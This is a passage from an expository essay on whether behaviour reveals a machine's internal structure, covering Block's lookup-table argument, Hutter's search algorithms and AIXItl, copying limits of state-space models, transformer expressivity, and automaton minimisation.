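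A table that covers only half of all possible conversations needs half as much storage as a complete one, so with the same storage it can handle conversations only 0.06 seconds longer. A machine that passes enough one-minute tests is therefore almost certainly doing something other than retrieving stored conversations. Shieber allows that his estimate of the universe's storage could be badly wrong, but even with 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a table could handle conversations of only about 800 words, which take four minutes to speak.

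The judge must choose the questions at random and keep them secret. Shieber points out that a transcript of a successful test proves little to anyone else, because the judge and the machine's makers could have agreed on the questions beforehand. He compares such a prearranged test to a "cooked demo", which impresses only people who don't know how it was prepared.

The argument works only if the judge chooses at random from a large range of remarks that need different replies. Almost all random strings of letters are gibberish, and Block's Aunt Bertha could answer every one of them by complaining about weird messages, so a machine could pass a test made of such strings with very little memory. Even then, we learn about the machine's capacity only within the range the judge draws from.

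### Is logical possibility enough?

Block expected the objection that his machine is too big to build. He roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, but replies that one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute an analysis of the concept of intelligence.

Block also considers the view that the definition is a law of human psychology. He answers that if anything makes the table impossible, it is physics, which limits how much a given space can store and how fast signals travel. We can imagine a world with different physics and the same human psychology, where the table exists and the supposed law is false. He also suggests that the table might fit inside a head in our own universe, if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that, according to current work on quantum gravity, the surface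 area of a region limits the information inside it, however finely matter divides. With that limit, his estimate falls from 27 seconds to 18.

Block's answer works against a definition of thinking, but Turing may not have been offering one. McDermott cites Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing claimed only that a machine that does well in the imitation game in the actual world thinks. A table that could never be built isn't a counterexample to that claim. McDermott says he doesn't see what difference other possible worlds make.

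It matters because it affects which machines we are comparing. If we include every logically possible machine, "converses sensibly for an hour" and "converses sensibly for an hour without a complete table" pick out different machines, because Block's table meets only the first description. If we include only machines that fit in the universe, the two descriptions pick out the same ones. Block and Shieber can both be right about this. But Shieber doesn't claim to have shown that the machines that fit in the universe and meet these descriptions are intelligent, only that Block's argument fails to show that the test is inadequate.

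### A limit on size is partly a condition on structure

A definition meant to hold in every possible world can include the size limit. Block credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with raising this objection at a conference in 1978. The amended definition says that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each further remark multiplies the resources the machine needs. McDermott mentions a similar proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek, who would require the machine to compress its information about the world into a reasonable size.

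Block replies that anyone who amends the definition this way concedes his point, and he is right. The table and an intelligent program could give the same replies to everything during the hour, yet only the program would meet the amended definition. The amended definition therefore isn't purely behavioural.

The same thing happens if we define a parity machine as one that "gives the parity of any hundred-digit string using fewer than a thousand stored entries". The switching machine meets this definition with four rules, one for each combination of state and digit. The table fails it, although it gives the same answer for every hundred-digit string.

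Such a definition is only partly structural, because it limits the machine's size but leaves its method open. A machine that splits the string in half, finds the parity of each half and combines the two would also qualify. An observer may even be able to check the machine's size without knowing its method. If so, we can treat size as something we observe, like the running time of a sorting program.

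Block also thinks the amended definition is ambiguous. If a machine only has to postpone the combinatorial explosion for long enough, a table that saves memory in clever ways might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may use methods that would need impossible amounts of time or memory on longer problems.

Shieber's version of the size limit avoids this difficulty. He requires a machine to keep replying sensibly in conversations at least as long as the logarithm of its storage, which is about as long as a table of the same size could last. Even a brain that stored 10²⁰ bits would have to converse for only about four seconds. People meet this condition easily, whether or not they could sustain a conversation for five hundred years. A complete table can't last longer than the required length, however much storage it has.

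Block also complains that the amendment is ad hoc, because it removes one counterexample without ruling out others. Shieber denies this, because a limit on storage is a precise way to exclude memorised answers, which were what seemed wrong with the table. But Block has another example, a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It could run for years on the same equations without a combinatorial explosion. Block suggests that it would only be computing trajectories, not thinking. The size limit doesn't settle whether he is right, because the computer isn't a table.

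### Are language models lookup tables?

Some people describe large language models as giant lookup tables. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits at 16 bits each. At Shieber's rate of five bits per word, that is enough for a complete table only if prompts have fewer than nine words.

At the same rate, there are about 10³⁰ likely prompts of twenty words. This happens to match the psychologist George Miller's estimate, which Block quotes, of the number of grammatical English sentences of that length. There would be 10¹⁸ such prompts for each of the model's parameters, so the model can't store a separate answer to each prompt.

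A model could still be a partial table. People don't choose their prompts at random, so stored answers to common questions might cover many of the prompts they send. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), an unfinished draft, proposes that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. It predicts that a model will be far better at chess than at "chmess", a version with slightly different rules, and that the change will hurt a typical person's play much less.

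This is mainly a theory about which tasks models succeed at, and much depends on what counts as "sufficiently similar". Block's table, by contrast, retrieves only exact matches. The draft also accepts that models can do a rare task, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and then naming the capital of Bolivia, by breaking it into common ones. A system that breaks up a task, looks up the parts and combines the results works more like Book B than Book A. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes generative AI as "information retrieval and synthesis", whereas a pure lookup table only retrieves.

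*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a claim about the structure of language models. Its author had expected systems as capable as today's to pursue goals ruthlessly, and was surprised that they mostly don't. The post suggests that a model contains a huge collection of circuits, small sets of components that each carry out a computation. The circuits are "shallow" because each can take only a few steps in sequence, and they overlap, so the same components serve many circuits. The model selects circuits that suit the prompt. The author thinks this fits how models tackle hard problems, often trying one strategy after another without learning much from the details of each failure.

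The entries in this "table" are procedures, which makes it very different from Block's. One guess, which the post calls extremely speculative, is that a trillion-parameter model holds fewer than a quadrillion (10¹⁵) circuits. Even if the model used only one circuit for each of the 10³⁰ twenty-word prompts, each circuit would then have to serve at least 10¹⁵ prompts on average, which a stored answer to a single prompt can't do.

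If there are nearly as many circuits as the author allows, they can't be separate entries either. There would be about sixty for every bit in the model, so they would have to share almost everything. The post's most hopeful suggestion is that safety training could check nearly all the circuits and remove the bad ones. But changing one circuit would probably affect many others, whereas we could change one of Aunt Bertha's stored replies and leave the rest alone.

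Several replies to the post accept its general picture but doubt its conclusions. One commenter points out that simple circuits can be combined to produce almost any behaviour, just as logic gates can make up any program. If so, calling the parts shallow tells us little about the whole. Another says that people mostly rely on shallow habits too. *Against LLM reductionism* objects more generally that calling models "massive look-up tables" suggests they can't generalise to unfamiliar data, despite evidence that they can learn general algorithms.

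Commenters also question the claim that a language model can remember little from one step to the next. A model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The author treats each token, which holds roughly ten bits, as a bottleneck because the model must pass its results through it. Commenters answer that later steps can also read many of the model's earlier internal results directly. This access is limited because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and one commenter puts the number of layers at around a hundred.

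The author admits that the theory doesn't yet account for models that write out long chains of reasoning. Book B shows why this is a serious gap. Most of its 600 look-ups depend on earlier ones, so a model with a hundred layers probably couldn't follow it line by line before writing its first token. It would need a method with fewer sequential steps, such as working on all the columns at once. But if the model can write down running totals, it can follow Book B, because it then has little to work out before each token.

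## Why do systems that agree in the limit differ under finite resources?

A finite table can give the parity of all strings of up to n digits, for any fixed n, but it can't cover strings of every length, because every finite table has a longest entry.

The true claim and the false one differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is":

- For every length, there is a table that is right up to that length.
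- There is a table that, for every length, is right up to that length.

The true claim allows a different table for each length, while the false one requires a single table for all lengths. Similarly, every number has a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others.

Two systems, or two families of systems, agree in the limit if they give the same outputs when time, memory, data or size can grow without bound. The family of parity tables agrees with the switching machine in the limit, although no single table does. The same switching machine works on strings of any length, but longer strings need a new table, and someone with a fixed amount of storage has only one table from the family.

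Like Block, Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that a finite table could cover every conversation up to a fixed length, which he generously sets at 10²⁰ bits. A program that could hold all these conversations therefore exists, so a sceptic who doubts that computers can pass Turing's test would have to claim that every program that passes needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table's do. Aaronson finds no compelling evidence for this claim, but adds that even if it were true, nobody would have much hope of proving it at present.

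Aaronson argues that, even though human conversations are finite, it is useful to ask how a program's needs grow as conversations get longer, because growth rates capture differences that other comparisons miss. Whether a program takes n steps or 2n depends too much on details of technology, while asking only whether it takes finitely many steps ignores most of what we care about. The distinction between polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, falls between these extremes. But a growth rate doesn't determine how many steps a program takes for any particular n, and sometimes the constants it leaves out are all that matter.

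### Time: the fastest algorithm for everything

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a single algorithm that can do the work of almost any program. On large enough inputs, it is typically at most about five times slower than the fastest provably correct program.

Suppose we give Hutter's search algorithm bubble sort and a list to sort. It spends 10 per cent of its time searching all possible proofs in a formal system for ones showing that some other program gives the same outputs as bubble sort within a stated time. It spends another 10 per cent calculating those time limits for the given list. It spends the remaining 80 per cent running whichever program currently has the lowest limit, for one step, then two, then four, and so on, until a program finishes. If the list is long enough, it will find a proof that merge sort returns the same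 list sooner, and switch to merge sort.

Let p be any program that provably gives the right outputs, and let t(x) be a provable limit on its running time for the input x. Hutter proves that his algorithm takes no longer than

5 · t(x) + d · (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c.

The numbers d and c depend on p but not on the input. For many familiar programs, calculating the time limit takes far less time than running the program, so only the factor of five matters as the input grows.

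The constant c is enormous because it includes the steps spent searching for the proof. If the proof is L bits long, c is about 40 · 2^(L+1) times the number of steps needed to check one proof. Even if the proof for merge sort took only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, which is unrealistically short, c would be more than 8 × 10³⁰² steps. A computer running at 10¹⁸ steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ steps.

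Bubble sort needs that many comparisons only on a list of about 4 × 10¹⁵¹ items, far more than there are atoms in the universe. So although Hutter's algorithm is nearly as fast as merge sort in the limit, on any list that a computer could hold it finishes by running the bubble sort we gave it, long before its search reaches merge sort. It is slower than bubble sort alone on all these lists, taking up to almost four times as long, because it keeps restarting and spends a fifth of its time on the search.

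Hutter avoids the usual O() notation for growth rates as far as he can because it hides constants, treating 10⁴² as no different from 1. He also proves that the fastest program for a function is among the shortest ones, in the sense that a longer program can save only a finite number of steps, though that number could be 10³⁰². He ends by asking whether the search for programs that are fastest in the limit will usually lead to slow programs at practical sizes. His examples suggest that it will, though he allows that we may not have found better ones.

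### AIXI and its time-bounded version

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* applies similar ideas to a whole agent. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of q bits a weight of 2^(−q), so shorter programs count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights. No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can calculate these expected rewards exactly.

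AIXItl is a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most time t per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. During set-up, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proved never to overestimate this reward. At each step, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate.

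Each step runs about 2ˡ programs, so it takes time of the order of t · 2ˡ. If l is 100 bits, or about twelve characters, and t is a thousandth of a second, a single step could take 1.3 × 10²⁷ seconds. That is about three billion times the age of the universe, and allowing one more bit would double it. The set-up normally takes much longer than a step, because proofs about a program tend to be much longer than the program.

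Hutter expects AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI, "in some sense", as the limits on time, program length and proof length grow. Under finite limits the two can still differ greatly, as they do in codebreaking. A common method of encryption uses a public number that is the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. The instructions are short (find the primes, then decrypt), and AIXI can learn them from little information. Its definition ignores how long they take to carry out. AIXItl has to find the primes within its limits, and Hutter says that no practical amount of set-up time would be enough.

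AIXItl also shows how two systems can match in behaviour without being built alike. If a program of l bits is as capable as a person and can prove its claims about reward, AIXItl will do at least as well by its own measure of claimed reward, but it will take up to about 2ˡ times as long. AIXItl runs that program along with a vast number of others, most of them useless, whereas Block's table stores answers. Whether AIXItl "works things out" depends on whether it is enough that one program inside it does.

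### Memory: why a small state cannot copy a long string

Suppose a machine reads a string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and then has to repeat it. It can't look back at the string, so it can use only its internal state. If the state holds b bits, it can take at most 2ᵇ values. There are 2ᵇ⁺¹ strings of b + 1 digits, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. It will then give the same output for both, which is wrong for at least one of them.

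By the same counting, the machine can copy at most 2ᵇ of the 2ᴸ strings of length L, because each state leads to only one output. With a ten-bit state, it can copy at most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 strings of twenty digits, or about one in a thousand. The switching machine needs just one bit to find the parity of a string of any length, but with one bit a machine can copy at most two strings of each length.

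Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that this copying limit applies to every language model with a fixed-size state. A state-space model, for example, compresses everything it has read into such a state, so it takes fewer resources to run on long texts. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each new token can draw directly on stored information about every earlier one, so memory use grows with the text. More parameters or computing time would not remove the limit for fixed-state models, because the proof depends only on the number of possible states.

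"Repeat After Me: Transformers are Better than State Space Models at Copying" showed how a small transformer can copy long random strings. To choose the next token, the transformer takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the original and writes whatever came next there. This can go wrong if a sequence occurs twice. If it copies "banana" by matching pairs of letters, for example, it can't tell what to do after "na", which is followed once by "n" and once by the end of the word.

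Transformers trained to copy seemed to use this method. When Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated sequences in the strings, accuracy barely changed for sequences of up to four tokens but fell for sequences of five or more, as we would expect from a model that matches about five tokens at a time. The researchers also trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The fixed-state models' accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than those in training, while the best transformer remained almost perfect.

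The team then compared Pythia transformers with Mamba state-space models, all already trained on ordinary text. The smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, was better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion, at finding a number in a phone book of at least 70 entries.

The counting proof doesn't fully explain these results. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has room for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The larger Mamba models had enough room for the texts they failed to copy, but they had not learned to use it for copying. When the item to look up came before the text instead of after it, the models only had to check for a match, and fixed-state models trained on short strings did perfectly on longer ones.

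Jelassi and colleagues recommended combining the two designs, as recent hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 do. These models have both a fixed-size state and the attention mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier input. *Retrievit* (2026) found that hybrids retrieved information from their input better than pure state-space models, and could beat transformers when there was a lot to retrieve. Transformers still did best when one retrieved item led to another. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter hybrid that outperformed a largely comparable transformer on standard tests.

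*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on how hybrid models divide work between a fixed-size state and an attention memory. The researchers let a model read a text, then kept one of the two and reset the other before asking a question. They concluded that the model can't look things up in the fixed-size state. A hybrid can therefore copy a long text even though one of its main parts can't, and an observer who sees only the copies can't tell which part made them.

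### Steps and precision: what transformers can compute

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a fixed set of rules and an unlimited tape it can read and write. A type of system is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some system of that type can do the same computation. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proves that transformers are Turing-complete without any external memory. Other researchers have proved that transformers can't tell whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even for strings of every length. These results are consistent because they allow the transformer different resources.

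The relevant resources are precision, meaning how many bits the transformer uses for each number in its calculations, and how many intermediate tokens it can write before answering. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what different combinations allow. They use complexity classes, which group yes-or-no questions about strings by the resources needed to answer them at every length n. Four classes matter here:

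- **AC⁰** contains the questions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can answer, with a separate circuit for each length. A gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow as a polynomial in n, but the longest path through the circuit must stay the same.
- **TC⁰** is defined in the same way, but the circuits may also use majority gates, which output one if more than half of their inputs are ones.
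- **L** contains the questions that a Turing machine can answer with working memory proportional to log n.
- **P** contains the questions that a Turing machine can answer in a number of steps that is polynomial in n.

P contains TC⁰, which contains AC⁰. AC⁰ is strictly smaller than TC⁰. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is also strictly smaller than P, but nobody has proved it.

Parity, the question of whether a string has an odd number of ones, is the classic example of a problem in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰. A majority gate with constant inputs added can test whether a string has at least k ones. A circuit can run this test for every k at once and then use the results to check whether the count is odd, so its longest path doesn't grow with the string. Mathematicians have proved that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can't compute parity with a constant path length and a polynomial number of gates.

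Using a separate circuit for each length brings back the problem of "for every" and "there is". If we could choose the circuits freely, they could answer questions that no program can. Suppose the answer to a question depends only on the string's length, but no program can calculate the answer from the length. Each length still has a trivial circuit with the right answer built in. Kolaitis and Sengupta exclude such cases by considering only families in which a single simple procedure can construct the circuit for every length. The switching machine also has one procedure that works for every length.

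A transformer resembles these circuits because it has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is. It can find the parity of a string by first averaging the digits, which gives the fraction that are ones. A string of 1,000 digits has 1,001 possible fractions, and telling them apart takes about ten bits of precision. For a million digits, it takes about twenty. If the precision stays fixed while the strings get longer, different counts eventually round to the same value. Researchers therefore often allow precision proportional to log n, where n is the length of the string.

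*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much intermediate tokens add at this precision. These tokens make up the chain of thought, the text a model writes before answering. To compute parity, the model could write "even" or "odd" after each digit, so that each new token depends only on the previous token and one more digit. The transformer's output then serves the same purpose as the switching machine's state.

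This table combines their results with others from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta:

| Precision | Intermediate tokens | What transformers can answer at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None, or about log n | Only questions in AC⁰, so not parity |
| About log n bits | None, or about log n | Only questions in TC⁰ |
| About log n bits | About n | Any question that a machine with finitely many states can answer, and some others, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
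| About log n bits | Any polynomial in n | Exactly the questions in P |
| About log n bits | No limit | Anything that a Turing machine can |

Merrill and Sabharwal showed only that transformers with about log n intermediate tokens can solve no problems outside L, and later work tightened this bound to TC⁰. Some of Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results require small changes to the standard transformer, such as a more flexible way of rescaling the numbers inside it. They add that generating a polynomial number of tokens with a large model is probably impractical.

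To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved along the tape. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote then. The transformer's text takes the place of the tape, so the transformer is Turing-complete only if the text can grow without limit.

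Two papers appear to disagree about whether transformers with fixed precision can be Turing-complete. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that they can, while *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that no single transformer with finite precision is Turing-complete. Both can be right only if they use the terms differently. The earlier paper allows the context window, the text the model can use at once, to grow as needed. It treats the window as a queue, with the model reading from one end and writing at the other. The later paper emphasises that a transformer has limited precision as well as limited memory.

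No real model has an unlimited context window, so none is strictly Turing-complete, and no laptop is either. But a theoretical limit may not matter in practice. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives constructions in which precision has to grow only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation's length. With logarithms to base 2, this is about 5.3 for a trillion steps and about 6.3 for a trillion trillion. A designer who allowed a few spare bits would never notice this limit, but Hutter's constant is too large to ignore.

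These results also link behaviour to structure. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, argues that transformers without intermediate tokens stay within TC⁰ because their design lets them do so much computation in parallel. This parallelism makes them practical to train at a large scale, and the paper suggests that other designs with the same advantage will have similar limits. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, a system that could solve every problem in P at every input length must do more steps in sequence than such a transformer can. But no finite test could establish that a system answers correctly at every length, and a transformer that could in principle give the right answers may never learn to.

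### Data: twenty examples or a million

Suppose a learner must use examples to find a hidden rule about strings of twenty binary digits. The rule selects some of the positions and labels each string "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones in those positions. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible rules, one for each choice of positions. How many examples does the learner need to find the right one?

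A learner that knows the rule is of this kind can treat each example as an equation. With three digits, let a be 1 if the rule uses the first digit and 0 if it doesn't, and define b and c the same way for the second and third digits. If 001 is even, then c = 0. If 011 is odd, then b + c is odd, so b = 1. If 110 is odd, then a + b is odd, so a = 0. The rule uses only the middle digit, so the learner can work out the answers for all eight strings after seeing three.

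With twenty digits, twenty examples are enough if they are independent, meaning that none follows from the others. Randomly chosen examples are sometimes redundant, so the learner needs between 21 and 22 on average. It can then solve the equations in a fraction of a second and answer correctly for every string.

A learner that fills in a table has to see every one of the 1,048,576 rows, which takes about 15 million examples on average if they arrive at random, with repeats. After 22 examples, it knows at most 22 answers and has to guess the rest, so it gets only about half the strings right, while the other learner already gets them all right. Once both learners have seen every row, they give the same answers.

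The equation-solver does so well because the rule is of the kind it can represent. If the answers followed some other pattern, its equations might have no solution, or a solution that gives wrong answers for most new strings. The table would eventually be right about any pattern, but it learns nothing about the rows it hasn't seen, because for each of them exactly half of all possible patterns that fit the examples give the answer "odd". So learners that agree with unlimited data can differ at every smaller amount because of what is built into them, and their answers to new strings are evidence of what is built in.

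### Width: a limit without learned features

Neural networks can also grow in width, the number of units in each layer. Mathematicians often study infinitely wide networks because they are easier to analyse than finite ones. But an infinitely wide network can lack a structural property that every finite network leading up to it has.

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds them up and applies a simple function σ, and the network combines the results:

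f(x) = (1/√m) · [a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)].

Here wⱼ is the weights of unit j, and aⱼ scales that unit's contribution to the output. All of these start as random numbers whose typical size doesn't depend on m. A unit's response to the input x, σ(wⱼ·x), is called a feature. The random contributions partly cancel, so dividing by √m is enough to keep the output at a reasonable size.

Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, and dividing by √m makes that effect small. Each unit's weights therefore change by about 1/√m over training, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.001 for a million. Each unit's change alters the output by about 1/√m times 1/√m, or 1/m. But all m units move the output in the same direction, so together they change it by about 1, however wide the network is.

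As a network gets wider, it can still learn to give the right outputs on its training examples while its individual units hardly change. Every finite network changes its features during training, if only slightly, but the infinitely wide one keeps the features it started with and learns only how to combine them. If we define "learns features" by what happens to the units, the definition applies to every finite network but not to their limit, even though their outputs converge to the limit's.

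Keeping the same features affects what a network can learn from limited data. Apart from its random starting output, the infinite network computes its output for a new input by comparing that input with each training example, using a measure of similarity, called a kernel, fixed before training. With k examples, it can therefore only produce combinations of k functions fixed in advance.

This limitation is severe for the hidden rules about twenty digits. Any two of the 1,048,576 rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. On average over the rules, a combination of k fixed functions can account for at most k/1,048,576 of the variation in the answers, so accounting for half of it takes at least 524,288 examples. A table that outputs zero for every row it hasn't seen reaches this bound, so the infinitely wide network can't do better than the table on average over these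 rules.

This argument doesn't apply to a finite network, because its features can change to suit the rule. If the rule uses only two or three positions, some units may come to respond mainly to those. But ordinary training might still not find a rule involving many positions from 22 examples. Such rules are known to be hard for neural networks to learn, because a guess that gets most of the positions right does no better than chance.

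The result also depends on how we scale the networks as they grow. If we divide by m instead of √m, and make the training steps m times larger to compensate, each unit's weights change by about the same amount at every width, and the infinitely wide network does learn features. Any particular finite network could belong to either sequence, so we can't tell from its size alone which limit describes it better.

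## When can internal structure be worked out from behaviour?

Block's table shows that behaviour doesn't always reveal structure, but for some kinds of machine it reveals almost everything. The clearest case is a machine that reads one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. We can calculate from its behaviour alone how many states it needs and how it must move between them.

### When two histories lead to the same state

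A finite automaton has a finite set of internal states, including a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. Each state counts as either "yes" or "no". The switching machine for parity is an automaton with two states. *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959) describes an automaton as a black box with a keyboard for typing in a string and a light that shows the answer.

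Suppose we can see only the light. We type 01 followed by some continuation, then restart the machine and type 10 followed by the same continuation. If the answers differ for any continuation, the machine must have been in different states after 01 and 10, because an automaton in a given state always responds to a given continuation in the same way. If they never differ, one state would be enough for both histories. For parity, no continuation separates 01 from 10, since each contains a single 1, but 01 and 11 give different answers even with no continuation.

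We can therefore sort all histories into classes, putting two in the same class if no continuation separates them. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can produce a given behaviour if and only if the number of classes is finite. The number of classes is also the smallest number of states such an automaton can have. All automata of this size that produce the behaviour are identical except for the names of their states.

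Some simple behaviours have infinitely many classes. Rabin and Scott's example is recognising strings with a single one between equal numbers of zeros, such as 00100. After n zeros and a one, only n more zeros will complete the string. Each value of n therefore gives a different class, so no finite automaton can recognise exactly these strings.

### Merging a four-state counter

Suppose a parity machine has four states: 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each 1 in the string moves it to the next state, and from 3 it returns to 0. It answers "odd" in states 1 and 3 and "even" in states 0 and 2.

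To find the smallest machine with this behaviour, we group the states by their answers, {0, 2} for "even" and {1, 3} for "odd". We then check whether any digit sends two members of a group to different groups. A zero leaves every state unchanged. A one sends 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, both in the odd group, and sends 1 to 2 and 3 to 0, both in the even group. Neither group splits, so no further input can make two states in the same group give different answers. Merging each group into a single state gives the switching machine.

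The result depends on which counts produce a "yes". If the counter outputs "yes" only when the number of ones is a multiple of four, we start with the groups {0} and {1, 2, 3}. A one sends 3 to 0 but keeps 1 and 2 within their group, so we separate 3 from the others. Then a one sends 2 to 3 but 1 to 2, so we separate those two as well, and the machine needs all four of its states.

The same procedure reduces Turing's six-position wheel to three positions, and it also shrinks lookup tables. A tree of stored parity answers for strings of up to three digits has 15 places, including the start. The places after 01 and 10 have the same answers for every continuation, so we can merge them. If the tree has no answers for longer strings, merging leaves seven places: the start, and an "even" and an "odd" place after each of the three digits. The result is a switching machine that also counts the digits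 it has read. McDermott's compiler turned a program into a table without changing its behaviour, and merging reverses much of that conversion.

### What the smallest machine leaves open

A larger automaton can make distinctions that the smallest one doesn't, as the four-state counter does, but it can't make fewer. Among automata, "has at least two states" is therefore a behavioural definition for any given task, while "has exactly two states" is structural. Behaviour sets a minimum on what a machine must keep track of, and theorems about goal-directed agents are meant to establish the same kind of minimum.

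To work out the automaton's exact table of moves, we have to assume that it can reach all its states and that no two states give the same answers for every continuation of the input.

We also need to know what kind of machine we have. Rabin and Scott introduced automata that can choose between several moves and output "yes" if any sequence of choices ends in a "yes" state. These recognise the same sets of strings as ordinary automata, but two of the smallest ones for a task may have different structures. The theorem also doesn't apply to a machine that has access to the whole string at once and combines the parities of its two halves.

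### Moore's thought experiments

The Myhill-Nerode theorem assumes that we know the machine's answer to every string. Edward Moore's "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956) considers an experimenter who can only try inputs on a machine and watch its outputs for a limited time. Moore proved that, for any machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently on other inputs. For example, a machine with about 2,000 states could give the right parity for the first 1,000 digits and output "even" from then on.

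A finite experiment can be enough if we know a limit on the number of states. Rabin and Scott prove that if two automata differ, they differ on some string shorter than the product of their numbers of states. Suppose a machine has at most two states, and we restart it before each string. To compare it with the switching machine, we need to try only the 15 strings shorter than four digits, counting the empty string. If the machine gets them all right, it will give the right parity for strings of any length. The tree of stored answers also gets all 15 right, but it has more than two states, so we can't conclude that it will be right on longer strings.

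Even with such a limit, the experiment may be impractical. A parity machine could have a secret code of 100 digits. If a string begins with the code, the machine moves to the wrong one of its two parity states and gives the wrong parity from then on. It needs only 102 states, 100 to follow the code and two for parity. But a random string of at least 100 digits has only about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of starting with the code. An experimenter who knows the machine has at most 102 states knows how long the test strings must be, but can't try them all.

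### Networks with no redundant units

A similar theorem holds for simple neural networks. Take a network with one input, one output and a hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Swapping two units leaves the network's output unchanged because it only changes the order of addition. Reversing the signs of a unit's a, b and c also leaves the output unchanged, because the minus sign from tanh cancels the one from a. A network with ten different units can therefore be written with 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, different arrangements of weights.

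Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that there are no other ways if the network is irreducible, meaning that no network of this kind with fewer hidden units computes the same function. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, sets out what would make a network reducible:

- A unit has a = 0, so it contributes nothing.
- A unit has b = 0, so it contributes a constant that could be part of d.
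- Two units have the same b and the same c.
- Two units have the same b and c with both signs reversed.

The function 3 tanh(2x + 1) needs only one unit, but a network with two units could compute it as tanh(2x + 1) + 2 tanh(2x + 1), or divide the 3 between them in infinitely many other ways. A network like this, which has more units than its function needs, is called reducible. Farrugia-Roberts proves that we can gradually change the weights of a reducible network into those of any other network of the same size that computes the same function, without changing the function along the way. Random weights almost never make a network reducible. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and it may favour solutions with redundant units because they are simpler.

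Other mathematicians have extended Sussmann's result to deeper networks. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, prove that if two tanh networks with several layers have the same output, they have the same structure, provided their weights meet certain conditions, including that none is zero. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, describe the earlier results as showing that a network's function determines even its architecture, apart from certain symmetries, if the network meets such conditions.

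These theorems about networks, like the one about automata, assume that nothing inside is redundant. They also require the outputs to match exactly. A unit with a = 100, b = 0.01 and c = 0 computes almost exactly f(x) = x for inputs between −1 and 1, and so does one with a = 1,000, b = 0.001 and c = 0. Their outputs differ by less than 0.00004 over this range, although one has ten times the outgoing weight of the other. An observer who can't measure such a small difference can't tell which unit is in the network.

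### Why the method fails for programs in general

Working out a program's behaviour can be impossible even from its complete code. In 1953 Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of the function a program computes, such as being the parity function. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The case of parity shows why. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P and then gives the parity of its own input. The new program computes parity if P finishes, and never answers if P runs forever. We could therefore use an algorithm that always recognised parity programs to determine whether any given program finishes, but Turing had shown that no algorithm can do this.

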